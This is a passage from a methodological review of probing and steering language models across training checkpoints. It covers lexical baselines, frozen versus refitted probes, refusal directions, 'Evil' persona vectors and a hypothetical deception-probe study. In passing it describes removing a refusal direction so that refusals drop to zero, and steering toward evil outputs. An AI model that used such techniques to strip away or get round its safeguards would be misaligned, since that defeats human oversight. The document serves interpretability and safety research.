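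The lexical floor can be above chance even for natural statements. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on statements from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, and made false versions by swapping in another answer to the same kind of question. Memorisation again came first and truth second. But real answers aren't equally common. Suppose 60% of the people in a dataset speak French, 20% German and 20% Spanish, and each false statement replaces the true language with one of the other two at random. French then appears in 60% of the true statements and only 20% of the false ones, so a classifier that answers "true" whenever it sees "French", and "false" otherwise, is right 70% of the time. Truth datasets made from real facts therefore still need a lexical floor.

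Ravfogel and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B as their full-sized model. They gave it groups of four statements from CounterFact, with the first three either all true or all false, and fitted a probe to detect which. They also measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly.

| Step | Probe AUROC | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.467 | 0.006 |
| 3,000 | 0.587 | 0.242 |
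| 5,000 | 0.648 | 0.435 |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.547 |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 0.655 |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | 0.772 |
| 80,000 | 0.799 | 0.822 |
| 110,000 | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| 130,000 | 0.783 | 0.858 |
| 143,000 | 0.831 | 0.875 |

In Pythia, the probe improves gradually rather than abruptly, while the model is still memorising facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the signal. They suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They present their mechanism as one possible way for a representation of truth to form, and the Pythia results give little reason to think that it forms this way in large models.

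With such a gradual curve, the threshold largely determines the onset. The onset is step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) for an AUROC of 0.6, step 20,000 (42 billion) for 0.7 and step 60,000 (126 billion) for 0.8. If the score has to stay above the threshold, the onset for 0.8 moves to step 143,000, the last checkpoint, because the score dips at steps 80,000 and 130,000. Choosing 0.8 instead of 0.6 therefore delays the onset by at least 55,000 steps, far more than any of the disputed differences in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

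The step-0 score of 0.383 shows that a single untrained network can be a misleading baseline. The score of 0.587 at step 3,000 is a gain of 0.20 over that baseline and 0.09 over chance. But a network that scores below 0.5 doesn't contain less information than one that scores 0.5, because a probe that consistently ranked true contexts below false ones would be as informative as one that did the reverse. The low score may be noise from a small test set, or the true and false versions of a context may have been divided between the training and test splits. The two versions share most of their words, so a probe that relies on words would give the test version the wrong label, which is why Reblitz-Richardson keeps both halves of a pair together. If pairs were divided here, that would also have lowered the scores at the next few checkpoints, and truth would have become readable earlier than those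 scores suggest.

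## Early checkpoints and base models as lower bounds

Some model families have no checkpoint from before training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their study of persona vectors on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model whose earliest checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. Any study of how this model develops has to use a partly trained network as the baseline. Studies of post-training choose the base model as their baseline because they aim to find out what changed after pretraining.

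### What a partly trained baseline measures

Let $s_0$ be a probe's score at step 0, $s_k$ its score at an early checkpoint and $s_T$ its score at the end of training. Then

$$s_T - s_0 = (s_T - s_k) + (s_k - s_0)$$

Using checkpoint $k$ as the baseline captures only the change in score since that checkpoint. If the score had already risen by then, this change is a lower bound on what training contributed. If the score had fallen, the change overstates the contribution. Scores for word content can fall when training merges words with similar meanings.

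A baseline taken after the model has learned which words are alike leaves that learning out of the measured gain. In OLMo 2 1B, the probe score for morally loaded words rose by 0.37 between steps 0 and 36,000, but measured from step 4,000, the gain would be only 0.02. Crosscoders can miss early features for the same reason if their first checkpoint comes after 128 million tokens of training.

This can be an advantage if the claim is about something harder than word similarity. Suppose that at checkpoint $k$ the model places "poison" near "bomb" but doesn't distinguish "stop the disease" from "spread the disease". If a later checkpoint does better on such prompts, the improvement probably comes from how the model combines words. The step number alone doesn't show that word-level learning has levelled off by checkpoint $k$, so the researcher still has to check this, for example with prompts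 whose harmful words never appear in the probe's training set.

A late first checkpoint also limits how precisely we can date when a representation formed. Persona vectors already work at the first Apertus checkpoint, so they formed sometime in the first 210 billion tokens. This is compatible with the date of about 13 billion tokens for Olmo 3 but doesn't confirm it.

### Refitted and frozen probes

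A researcher can test whether the property is decodable at each checkpoint by fitting a new probe at each one. To test whether it is decodable along the same axis across checkpoints, the researcher can fit a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others.

The two can lead to opposite conclusions if training rotates the activations. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless prompts have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference-of-means direction is (4, 0), so the score depends only on the first coordinate. Further training then rotates all four activations by the same angle.

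| Rotation | First number, harmful | First number, harmless | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.13, 1.87 | −1.87, −0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 75° | −0.45, 1.48 | −1.48, 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90° | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 180° | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |

After a quarter turn, the harmful and harmless prompts have the same first numbers, so the frozen probe is at chance. The refitted direction, (0, 4), separates the classes as well as before. The frozen probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the property or hadn't yet learned it. In the 60° row, the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but the frozen probe still ranks every pair correctly.

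When researchers fit a probe for a property on the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints, the onset they find is when the final axis settled. The property may have been decodable along a different axis long before.

### Frozen probes on a base model's successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured rotation and transfer on the same prompts. The study uses four base models from the Qwen and Llama families and two successors of each. One is the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model and applied it unchanged to both successors, scaling their activations with the base model's means and standard deviations.

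The prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. Tsatsos tested every probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. The best text classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.728. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

| Base model | Base probe on base | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, refitted | Chat, frozen | Chat, refitted |
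|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Distillation rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning by 17.1° to 33.6°. The frozen probes lost little or nothing and trailed the refitted ones by only about 1 to 3 points. This is good evidence that the property stayed close to its old axis, but not that the scores are equal. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 4.5 points, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the eight test folds share most of their training data.

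Tsatsos derives how much a rotation should cost in a simple case. Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread $\sigma$, and the means of the two clouds are $d'\sigma$ apart. The AUROC of the best direction is then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Projecting the clouds onto a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the best one multiplies the distance between the means by $\cos\theta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For the distilled Llama model, the refitted AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to $d' = 2.09$. A rotation of 35.1° reduces this to 1.71, which predicts an AUROC of 0.886 for the frozen probe. The measured value is 0.897. In all four families, the frozen probes kept more separation on the distilled models than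 the formula predicts, possibly because part of the rotation was along directions that don't affect the probe's score.

To test whether safety training had affected this direction specifically, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The control directions rotated by similar amounts under distillation. Researchers who measure only how far a harmfulness direction moved could easily mistake a general change in the activations for a change in how the model represents harm.

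A frozen probe can also still rank prompts well when its threshold no longer works. When the base probes were applied to the distilled models, their AUROC on an independent test set changed by −0.015 to +0.042. But they flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless prompts written to sound harmful, compared with 29 to 42% on the base models. A frozen probe's accuracy may therefore fall at a later checkpoint even if the axis hasn't changed.

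Probe transfer is only informative if the model has changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's on the same prompts, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on the reinforcement learning checkpoints, and Tsatsos therefore left them out of the main study because they had barely changed.

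The same applies to checkpoints within a training run. Neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining may be so similar that any probe would transfer between them. Reporting the average similarity of their activations next to the transfer score would show how demanding the test was.

### Harmfulness before post-training, refusal after it

When a base model is the baseline, the difference between it and its post-trained version measures what post-training changed. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. They fitted harmfulness probes to the vectors that each attention and MLP block adds to the residual stream, and averaged the probes' AUROCs over layers. Post-training did not systematically increase the average AUROC for either type of block.

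To measure refusal, they passed the residual stream $h$ at each layer through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which gives a score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary. They then compared a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A block's contribution to this refusal evidence score (RES) is the change in the score from just before the block to just after it. The harm-selective part of that contribution is the average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones. For example, if an MLP block raises the score by an average of 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on harmless ones, its harm-selective contribution is 0.8.

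Total harm-selective writing by MLP blocks rose in all 18 pairs, and by attention blocks in 12. Weng and colleagues also repeated the measurement with 16 control vocabularies, to check that the blocks hadn't just started writing more strongly towards all words. Specificity is the positive writing towards refusal tokens divided by the median for the control vocabularies.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
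|---|---|---|
| Specificity, MLP blocks | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity, attention blocks | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers | 23% | 64% |

A specificity of 1.10 means the base models' MLP blocks wrote hardly more towards refusal than towards arbitrary sets of words. The main weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of model received different inputs. Weng and colleagues read the instruction-tuned models at the end of a chat template, where an answer is about to begin, and the base models at the last token of the prompt. When they repeated the comparison on six pairs with the same input and position, MLP writing still increased in all six, but the pattern across layers varied. The shift towards late layers is therefore less certain than the increase.

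The recognition result needs a lower baseline than the base model. If a probe can decode harmfulness from a base model, safety training isn't needed for that score. Pretraining may not be needed either, since the untrained step-0 checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B reaches about 0.9 on an easy dataset. Tsatsos provides better evidence that base models represent more than the words, because probes on the base models beat the best text classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20. A comparison with untrained versions of the same models would strengthen this evidence.

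Whether post-training leaves recognition unchanged also depends on the test. On XSTest, the refitted probes score about 2 to 5 points higher on the chat model than on the base model in all four families. On the independent prompts, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 0.702 on the base model to 0.755 on the chat model with the frozen probe, and to 0.815 with a refitted one. Instruction tuning seems to have made harmfulness easier to read there, and the frozen probe detected only about half of the improvement. Tsatsos reads the residual stream at one well-chosen layer, whereas Weng and colleagues average the outputs of all the blocks, which could hide a gain in a few layers.

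### What a low cosine similarity can show

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes the strongest claim that post-training builds something new. It argues that Olmo 3 7B learns moral content during pretraining, but that its refusal direction comes largely from post-training. Most of the evidence for this timing consists of cosine similarities between directions from different training stages.

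| Comparison in Olmo 3 7B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Moral content, step 1,000 and end of pretraining | 0.869 |
| Moral content, base model and after SFT | 0.757 |
| Harmful against harmless requests in the base model, refusal in the instruction-tuned model | 0.155 |
| 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations' covariance | 0.070 |
| Typical value for two unrelated directions | 0.012 |

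Noise in the estimates barely lowers the cosine of 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson split the 800 prompts in half 200 times and found a reliability of 0.99 for both directions, so correcting for noise raises the cosine only to 0.156. The cosine also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 at 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so the base model's direction wasn't moving towards the refusal direction shortly before post-training began. However, that stage covers only 50 billion tokens, so this result shows little about the rest of pretraining.

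Reblitz-Richardson contrasts refusal's similarity of 0.155 with the 0.999 that the moral directions reach by the end of pretraining. But the 0.155 was measured between a base model and a post-trained one, and the 0.999 between two stages of pretraining. The moral figure comparable to 0.155 is 0.757, a rotation of about 41° that happens during SFT. Refusal and moral content still differ greatly, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.155 and 0.999. The moral figure then stays between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Without a measure of how much the activations changed during those stages, this stability could mean that the model barely changed.

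Reblitz-Richardson also measures the two properties at different places in the text, averaging over the words of a story or statement for moral content but reading refusal at the control token that precedes the assistant's answer. A chat model's decision to refuse or comply becomes visible at that token, but a base model has had little training that would lead it to use the token this way. Post-training might therefore change every direction at that token a great deal. Comparing refusal with control directions like Tsatsos's, read at the same token, would show whether refusal changes more than unrelated properties do.

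The base model's direction may not represent refusal. Base models don't refuse reliably, and Reblitz-Richardson obtains the base direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. If the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, we would expect that direction to have a low cosine with the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson finds a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions when both come from the finished GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The base model could still have a refusal direction that this contrast missed. Tsatsos cites two studies from 2024 that found structure related to refusal in base models.

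Persona vectors can be far apart in direction and still have the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited the *Evil* persona from the finished Olmo 3 base model separately with a character description, dialogue and stories. The cosine between any two of the resulting vectors was below 0.5, but each made the model's continuations more evil on average, including on prompts written in the other two formats. The vector from the earliest usable checkpoint has a cosine of about 0.3 with the final one, and it also makes continuations more evil.

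Cosines also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across folds, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. Dividing the coordinates by the base model's standard deviations gave a stable value of 0.82.

The cosine of 0.155 is still informative. Under Tsatsos's formula, if the refusal direction separates two classes with an AUROC of 0.99, a direction with a cosine of 0.155 to it would reach only 0.64. The low cosine therefore shows that post-training changed which direction separates the classes at that token, but not that the base model had no mechanism for refusal. Weng and colleagues provide better evidence for that stronger claim because they measure how the blocks change the scores of refusal words, which doesn't require the two models to share coordinates. Together,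 the two studies make it likely that post-training creates most of the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson removed the instruction-tuned model's refusal direction, and the model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero. Removing the base model's direction from that model instead would test more directly whether the refusal direction is new. If the refusal rate did not change, that would be much better evidence of a new direction than the cosine between the two directions.

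### Persona vectors and their controls

A steering experiment can take a direction from one checkpoint and apply it to another, so any report of an onset should identify both.

| Supplies the vector | Receives it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 checkpoints, for personas | The same checkpoint | Works from about 13 billion tokens for *Evil*, much later and weakly for *Humorous* |
| Olmo 3 base checkpoints, for personas | The finished base model and the SFT, DPO and RLVR models | Early vectors still steer, and later ones tend to work better |
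| Six Olmo 3 checkpoints, for harmfulness | The finished assistant | Unreliable from the earliest checkpoints, usable from about step 100,000, strongest from post-training |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints, the first three at 4.2, 8.4 and 13 billion tokens. They could not obtain a vector before the third, because the model's continuations were incoherent or failed to express the persona. At about 13 billion tokens, the *Evil* vector already had close to its full steering effect. This suggests that the 13-billion-token mark reflects when the model became fluent enough to write usable text. It is an upper bound on when the representation emerged, which could have been earlier but not later, although Moskvoretskii and colleagues call it a lower bound.

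They compared the real vectors with two kinds of control, each applied at the same layer and strength. One was a random direction. The other was a difference of means recomputed after randomly flipping the "evil" and "harmless" labels on the texts behind the real vector. They tested all four personas at five checkpoints, with three random seeds per control. Both controls had effects close to zero, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large, so a general disturbance of the network can't explain the result.

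With three draws of a control, the smallest possible Monte Carlo $p$ is 0.25, so the evidence is the size and consistency of the effects, not their statistical significance. Random directions may also be unusually weak controls if they are drawn without regard to the activations' covariance. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem with GPT-OSS. Inserting arguments for compliance into the model's reasoning moved its activations along the refusal direction by an amount that looked meaningful, but about one in five random directions matched to the activations' covariance showed at least as much movement.

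Neither control rules out the possibility that the vector works by promoting particular words. Evil continuations contain more words such as "kill" than harmless ones, and a difference-of-means vector will include that difference. Adding the vector to the residual stream may then only make violent words more likely, and a judge would tend to rate the resulting text as evil. One steered continuation from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens fits this explanation. Asked to continue a sentence about a character's business competitors, the model wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, then continued with more about killing. The judge gave the continuation 89.5 out of 100 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

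Flipping the labels removes the differences in both vocabulary and persona, so it can't show which one is responsible for the effect. One could instead make a vector from neutral reports of violence, such as news stories, and compare its effect with that of the *Evil* vector. One could also average the checkpoint's own token vectors separately over the evil and harmless continuations, and steer with the difference. If either vector worked as well as the *Evil* vector at 13 billion tokens, the early date would be when a representation of violent vocabulary forms, rather than one of the persona.

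### Early vectors in finished models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that personas originate in pretraining, and that post-training changes only how strongly the model expresses them. The results do show that post-training left the finished model responsive to directions extracted from early checkpoints. They don't show that the early network used those directions, because the effect of steering depends on the network that receives the vector. For a small push, it is approximately

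$$\Delta \approx c\,\mu\; g \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the vector, $c\mu$ is the length of the push, and $g$ is the gradient of the trait's rating in the receiving model, which measures how much the rating rises for each unit of movement. The network that supplied $v$ doesn't appear in the formula except through $v$ itself.

Suppose the finished model's persona vector is (1, 0) and the gradient of its rating is (10, 0). An early checkpoint's vector is (0.3, 0.95), which has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one. In the finished model, a push of length 1 raises the rating by 10 along the final vector and by 3 along the early one. But if the early checkpoint's later layers don't use either coordinate, its own gradient is (0, 0), and the early vector has no effect there. That vector could have come from a difference in vocabulary that later training happened to preserve and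 connect to behaviour.

Evidence about the early network has to come from steering that network, as in the first row of the table. But steering shows only that the network responds to the vector. To show that the network normally uses the direction, one would have to remove the direction while the model continues a prompt about an evil character, and check that the continuation becomes less evil than it does after removing random directions. Applying the finished model's vector to early checkpoints would instead show when the network begins to respond to the final direction.

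Early vectors do not always transfer to later models. Apertus was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and *Evil* vectors from before 13 trillion had almost no effect on its instruction-tuned version. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly remained effective on the same model.

The harmfulness directions that Maruyama and Pace took from Olmo 3 suggest a much later date than the personas do. The researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant, which refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions without steering. Early directions made its output incoherent and did not reliably control refusal even when scaled to the size of the activations. Directions from about step 100,000, or 420 billion tokens, had modest effects in the expected direction. Directions from post-training checkpoints worked best, and even small pushes could greatly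 increase refusals. Pushing away from harmfulness lowered the refusal rate only slightly, which makes sense if harmfulness is only one input to refusal.

The dates of 13 and 420 billion tokens don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in many ways. Maruyama and Pace's directions come from prompts in two different datasets, so at early checkpoints they may mainly reflect vocabulary and phrasing. The persona vectors come from text that the model itself wrote, filtered for the trait. One experiment measured refusals and the other a rating of the persona. The strength of the push may also matter. Maruyama and Pace used coefficients of at least 1 in either direction, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues used about half the length of the activations. If the scaling is comparable, the pushes in the harmfulness experiment were at least twice as strong, which would make incoherence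 more likely. Running both kinds of vector through the same procedure, with a range of strengths for each source checkpoint, would show how much of the difference in dates is due to the property being studied.

### Separately trained runs as baselines

A comparison between checkpoints shows that something changed during an interval of training, but not which data caused it. To answer that, researchers can train a second model with different data and use it as the baseline. Sam and colleagues did this for safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, and varied when they introduced a package of safety interventions:

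- rewritten versions of harmful web texts that explain why the content is dangerous;
- examples of harmful requests followed by refusals;
- in some runs, a special token inserted into harmful texts to mark them as potentially unsafe.

The interventions started at the beginning of training, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. A fourth model received no interventions and saw only safe text. After training, Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to each model's final layer to distinguish web texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe. The earlier the interventions had started, the better the probes separated the two classes, especially in the runs with the special token.

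This is stronger evidence about the cause than a curve through one run's checkpoints, because the researchers changed the data. But the start time is confounded with the amount of safety data. A model trained with the interventions from the beginning has them for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for the 20% start and 240 billion for the 60% start. The better separation could therefore come from more exposure rather than earlier exposure. Giving each model the same 240-billion-token block of safety training at a different point in the run would distinguish these explanations, although the models would then differ in how much ordinary training came after the block.

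The runs also differ in factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, the model with interventions from the start scored 12.7%, and the one whose interventions began at 60% scored 5.8%. If the first model learned more from its data, probes for many properties might do better on it. A probe for something unrelated to safety, such as whether a text is about sport, would serve as a control. Predicting the special token also trains the model to recognise unsafe text, so the training in those runs targets better separation almost directly.

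The runs with the best separation weren't always the safest. With ordinary sampling, the base models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining completed fewer harmful requests than the one whose interventions began at the start. With a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the special token, starting early was best. A developer who chose the start time by probe score alone would have picked a model that was less safe under ordinary sampling.

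Comparing separate runs usually requires refitting the probe for each run. Directions in networks with different random starting weights need not match, so a frozen probe fitted to one network could fail on another even if both represent harmfulness equally well. Tsatsos cites an experiment on models with hidden harmful behaviours, in which directions for detecting those behaviours transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

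Researchers also can't interpret differences smaller than the variation between training runs. Sam and colleagues report error bars for ordinary sampling based on five seeds. They describe their search method as deterministic, so those seeds evidently vary the sampled text and not the training. Repeating at least one of the four settings with new starting weights would show how much probe scores differ between runs that received the same data in the same order.

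## Choosing baselines for a given claim

The sentence "the model represents deception from step 10,000" could mean that a probe can read deception from the activations, that training made it readable, or that the model uses that information when generating text. Each meaning needs a different comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed among the main ways that interpretability results go wrong, and gives the example of reporting linear decodability as evidence that the network computes a concept.

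| Claim about a property | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Decodable | Chance, with shuffled labels as a check on the procedure |
| Learned in training | Several untrained models |
| More than vocabulary | A text classifier and untrained models, on prompts whose words don't give away the label |
| Added by post-training | The base model, with the same prompts, format and token position |
| Used by the model | Removing the direction, compared with removing random and unrelated directions |

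The same result can look very different depending on the baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for which of ten emotions a description expresses, and its best probe is 63.6% accurate. That is 53.6 points above chance and 53.0 above a probe fitted to shuffled labels, but only 9.0 above word counts and 9.1 above a probe on the token vectors. The 9-point gap supports the claim that the probe detects more than vocabulary, but layers with random weights might account for some of it, and the paper has no untrained-model baseline.

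A baseline can also suit one of a paper's claims but not another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five kinds of moral content were each separable from text about social norms in all seven base models tested, with an AUROC above 0.55 at the best layer. The paper concludes that moral structure emerges from pretraining and that post-training rewires it without introducing it. The base models are good evidence that post-training didn't introduce the structure. Showing that pretraining did would also require testing untrained versions of the models, because an AUROC of 0.55 is easy to reach if the two kinds of text differ at all in their words.

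The claim in the last row requires an intervention, however high the probe score. Belinkov reviews two experiments with different results. In one, researchers used a probe for subject–verb number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. In the other, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the activations, and found that removing a property with a high probe score didn't necessarily hurt the model's performance much.

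### An invented study of deception

In a hypothetical study, a researcher probes the pretraining checkpoints of a base model for deception. The researcher trains the probe on sales conversations in which the seller either misleads the customer or is honest, and tests it on 200 new conversations of each kind. Every checkpoint processes the same conversations, so the study concerns deception in text the model is given, and can't show whether the model itself is deceiving anyone.

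The researcher later adds a transfer test. The probe is unchanged, but the new test conversations are between employees and managers, and the employee either hides a mistake or reports it. Few of the words that distinguish the sales conversations help here. All scores are AUROCs.

| | Sales conversations | Transfer to workplace conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Step 0 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
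| 20 random draws, standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 random draws, highest score | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Step 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

On the sales conversations, the probe scores well above chance at step 0, so the onset is step 0 if chance is the baseline. If the untrained model is the baseline, the onset is step 2,000, where the probe's score of 0.83 beats all 20 random draws and the Monte Carlo test gives $p = 0.048$. The test passes only narrowly, since a single draw scoring 0.83 would have raised $p$ to 0.095 and moved the onset to step 10,000.

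The probe scores 0.01 below the word-count baseline at step 2,000. The onset is step 10,000, where the probe scores 0.04 above the baseline. With 200 test conversations of each kind, the standard error of that gain is about 0.02, assuming that the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With 50 of each kind, it would be about 0.04, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the probe had beaten the baseline.

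In the transfer test, only the checkpoint at step 100,000 beats the word counts and the random draws. The change therefore came between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or between 21 and 210 billion tokens at OLMo 2 1B's batch size.

| Comparison | Onset | Sentence that the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Step 0 | A linear probe can tell these deceptive conversations from these honest ones at every checkpoint. |
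| Untrained models | Step 2,000 | By step 2,000, training had made the two kinds of conversation easier to separate. |
| Word counts | Step 10,000 | By step 10,000, a probe on the activations separated them better than word counts did. |
| Transfer | Step 100,000 | By step 100,000, a direction fitted to dishonest selling also detected hidden mistakes at work. |

If the researcher wants to give one date for a representation of deception, the transfer result is the best choice, with the others reported next to it. But dishonest sellers and employees who hide mistakes have other things in common, such as behaving badly, so the direction might represent wrongdoing in general. Conversations in which someone openly admits to theft would help test this, because a direction for deception should give them low scores.

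### Objections to strict floors

A probe can score below a lexical floor even when the model has learned something real. At step 2,000 in the invented study, the probe scores slightly below the lexical floor set by word counts, but 0.05 above a probe on the untrained model. Training may have moved the vectors for "pretend" and "conceal" closer together. That change need not lift the probe above the floor, because a text classifier with enough labels can learn separately that each word is suspicious.

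One of the four studies that Garg re-examined has this problem. Its probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2's chat model with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The users were role-played, and the conversations were meant to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of them. This seems the right way to interpret any probe that fails to beat a lexical floor. The dataset can't show whether the model has the representation, though a comparison with untrained models can still show that training changed something.

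Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score penalises a layer for information that it has lost and the baseline still has. Conditional probing removes this penalty by giving the probe the baseline's inputs as well as the activations. When Hewitt and colleagues measured how much ELMo's second layer adds to a word's own vector for predicting its part of speech, they got 0.16 bits by subtraction and 0.20 bits by conditional probing. But if a learned representation coincides completely with vocabulary, the conditional gain over word counts is still zero. Random activations can also add a little to word counts by carrying word order, so researchers should compute the conditional gain for untrained models as well.

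When a representation and the vocabulary coincide, only new prompts can separate them. In Garg's analysis of truth probes, a text classifier is 97 to 99% accurate on two datasets of statements that compare numbers. A probe has almost no room to do better, so someone who saw only those scores might dismiss it. But when Garg trained the classifier on those two datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97% on the same transfer.

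#### Compressed gains near the ceiling

AUROC can't exceed 1, so equal gains become harder to achieve as the score rises. In the invented study, the probe gains 0.05 between each checkpoint and the next, but these three gains reduce the number of wrongly ranked pairs by 23%, 29% and 42%.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) plots the error, $1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$, on a logarithmic scale. The paper fits probes for true and false statements to seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Plotted as AUROC, the scores seem to level off as the models grow, but the error falls from 0.18 to 0.056, in nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

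As with error reduction, the choice of scale affects the onset only if the criterion is a minimum improvement over the floor. A researcher who required the deception probe to beat word counts by 0.10 would find no onset, because no checkpoint reaches 0.94, even though the last one avoids 56% of the word-count classifier's errors. A logarithmic scale is less reliable near the ceiling, where a few mislabelled prompts can double a very small error. If word counts score above 0.95 or so, collecting harder prompts is better than changing the formula. Wu and Wei found that probes came close to the ceiling with only 32 labels on some public safety datasets, and they built six new datasets from minimal pairs to avoid this.

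#### Failed probes and absent representations

A linear probe can fail because it has the wrong target. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. According to Garg, a linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty is 74% accurate, which is worse than the 80% from assigning each disc the colour of the player who placed it and ignoring later flips. When a linear probe on the same activations instead predicts "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, it reaches 99%, compared with a floor of 81%. A researcher who tried only the colours could have concluded that the network doesn't track flips.

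Too few labels can also make a probe fail, and small models need more labels than large ones. Wu and Wei's fitted curves for true and false statements imply that with 1,000 labels, a probe that reads all layers would score about 0.54 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.86 on the largest. With a million labels, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.94. If early checkpoints resemble small models in this respect, a probe trained on few labels will date the onset too late.

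The objection is therefore correct, and it limits what we can conclude from an onset. A score that passes its baselines at step 10,000 shows that the property was readable by then, but the failure at step 2,000 shows only that this probe couldn't read it with these labels at this layer and token. Braun similarly describes a negative probing result as weak evidence of absence.

Researchers can still narrow down why a probe failed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), on lie detection, computes an upper bound for each test dataset by fitting a new probe to half of it and testing the probe on the other half. In the invented study, the sales probe scores 0.55 on the workplace conversations at step 10,000. Suppose a new probe fitted to those conversations scores 0.85 at the same checkpoint, while word counts and untrained models score at most 0.70. Then the activations contain learned information about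 both kinds of deception, but along different directions. If the new probe also fails, the researcher can try more labels, other layers or a non-linear probe. A non-linear probe needs its own scores from untrained models, because it may also extract more from random activations.

### Missing checkpoints, closed models and compute

Many developers release a finished model without its training checkpoints. If the architecture is public, researchers can still build untrained versions and test whether training made a property easier to read, but they can't tell when the change happened. If the developer didn't describe the initialisation, researchers can give the untrained weights the same variance as the trained ones and report that they did so. To test a claim about post-training, they also need the base model, which some developers keep private.

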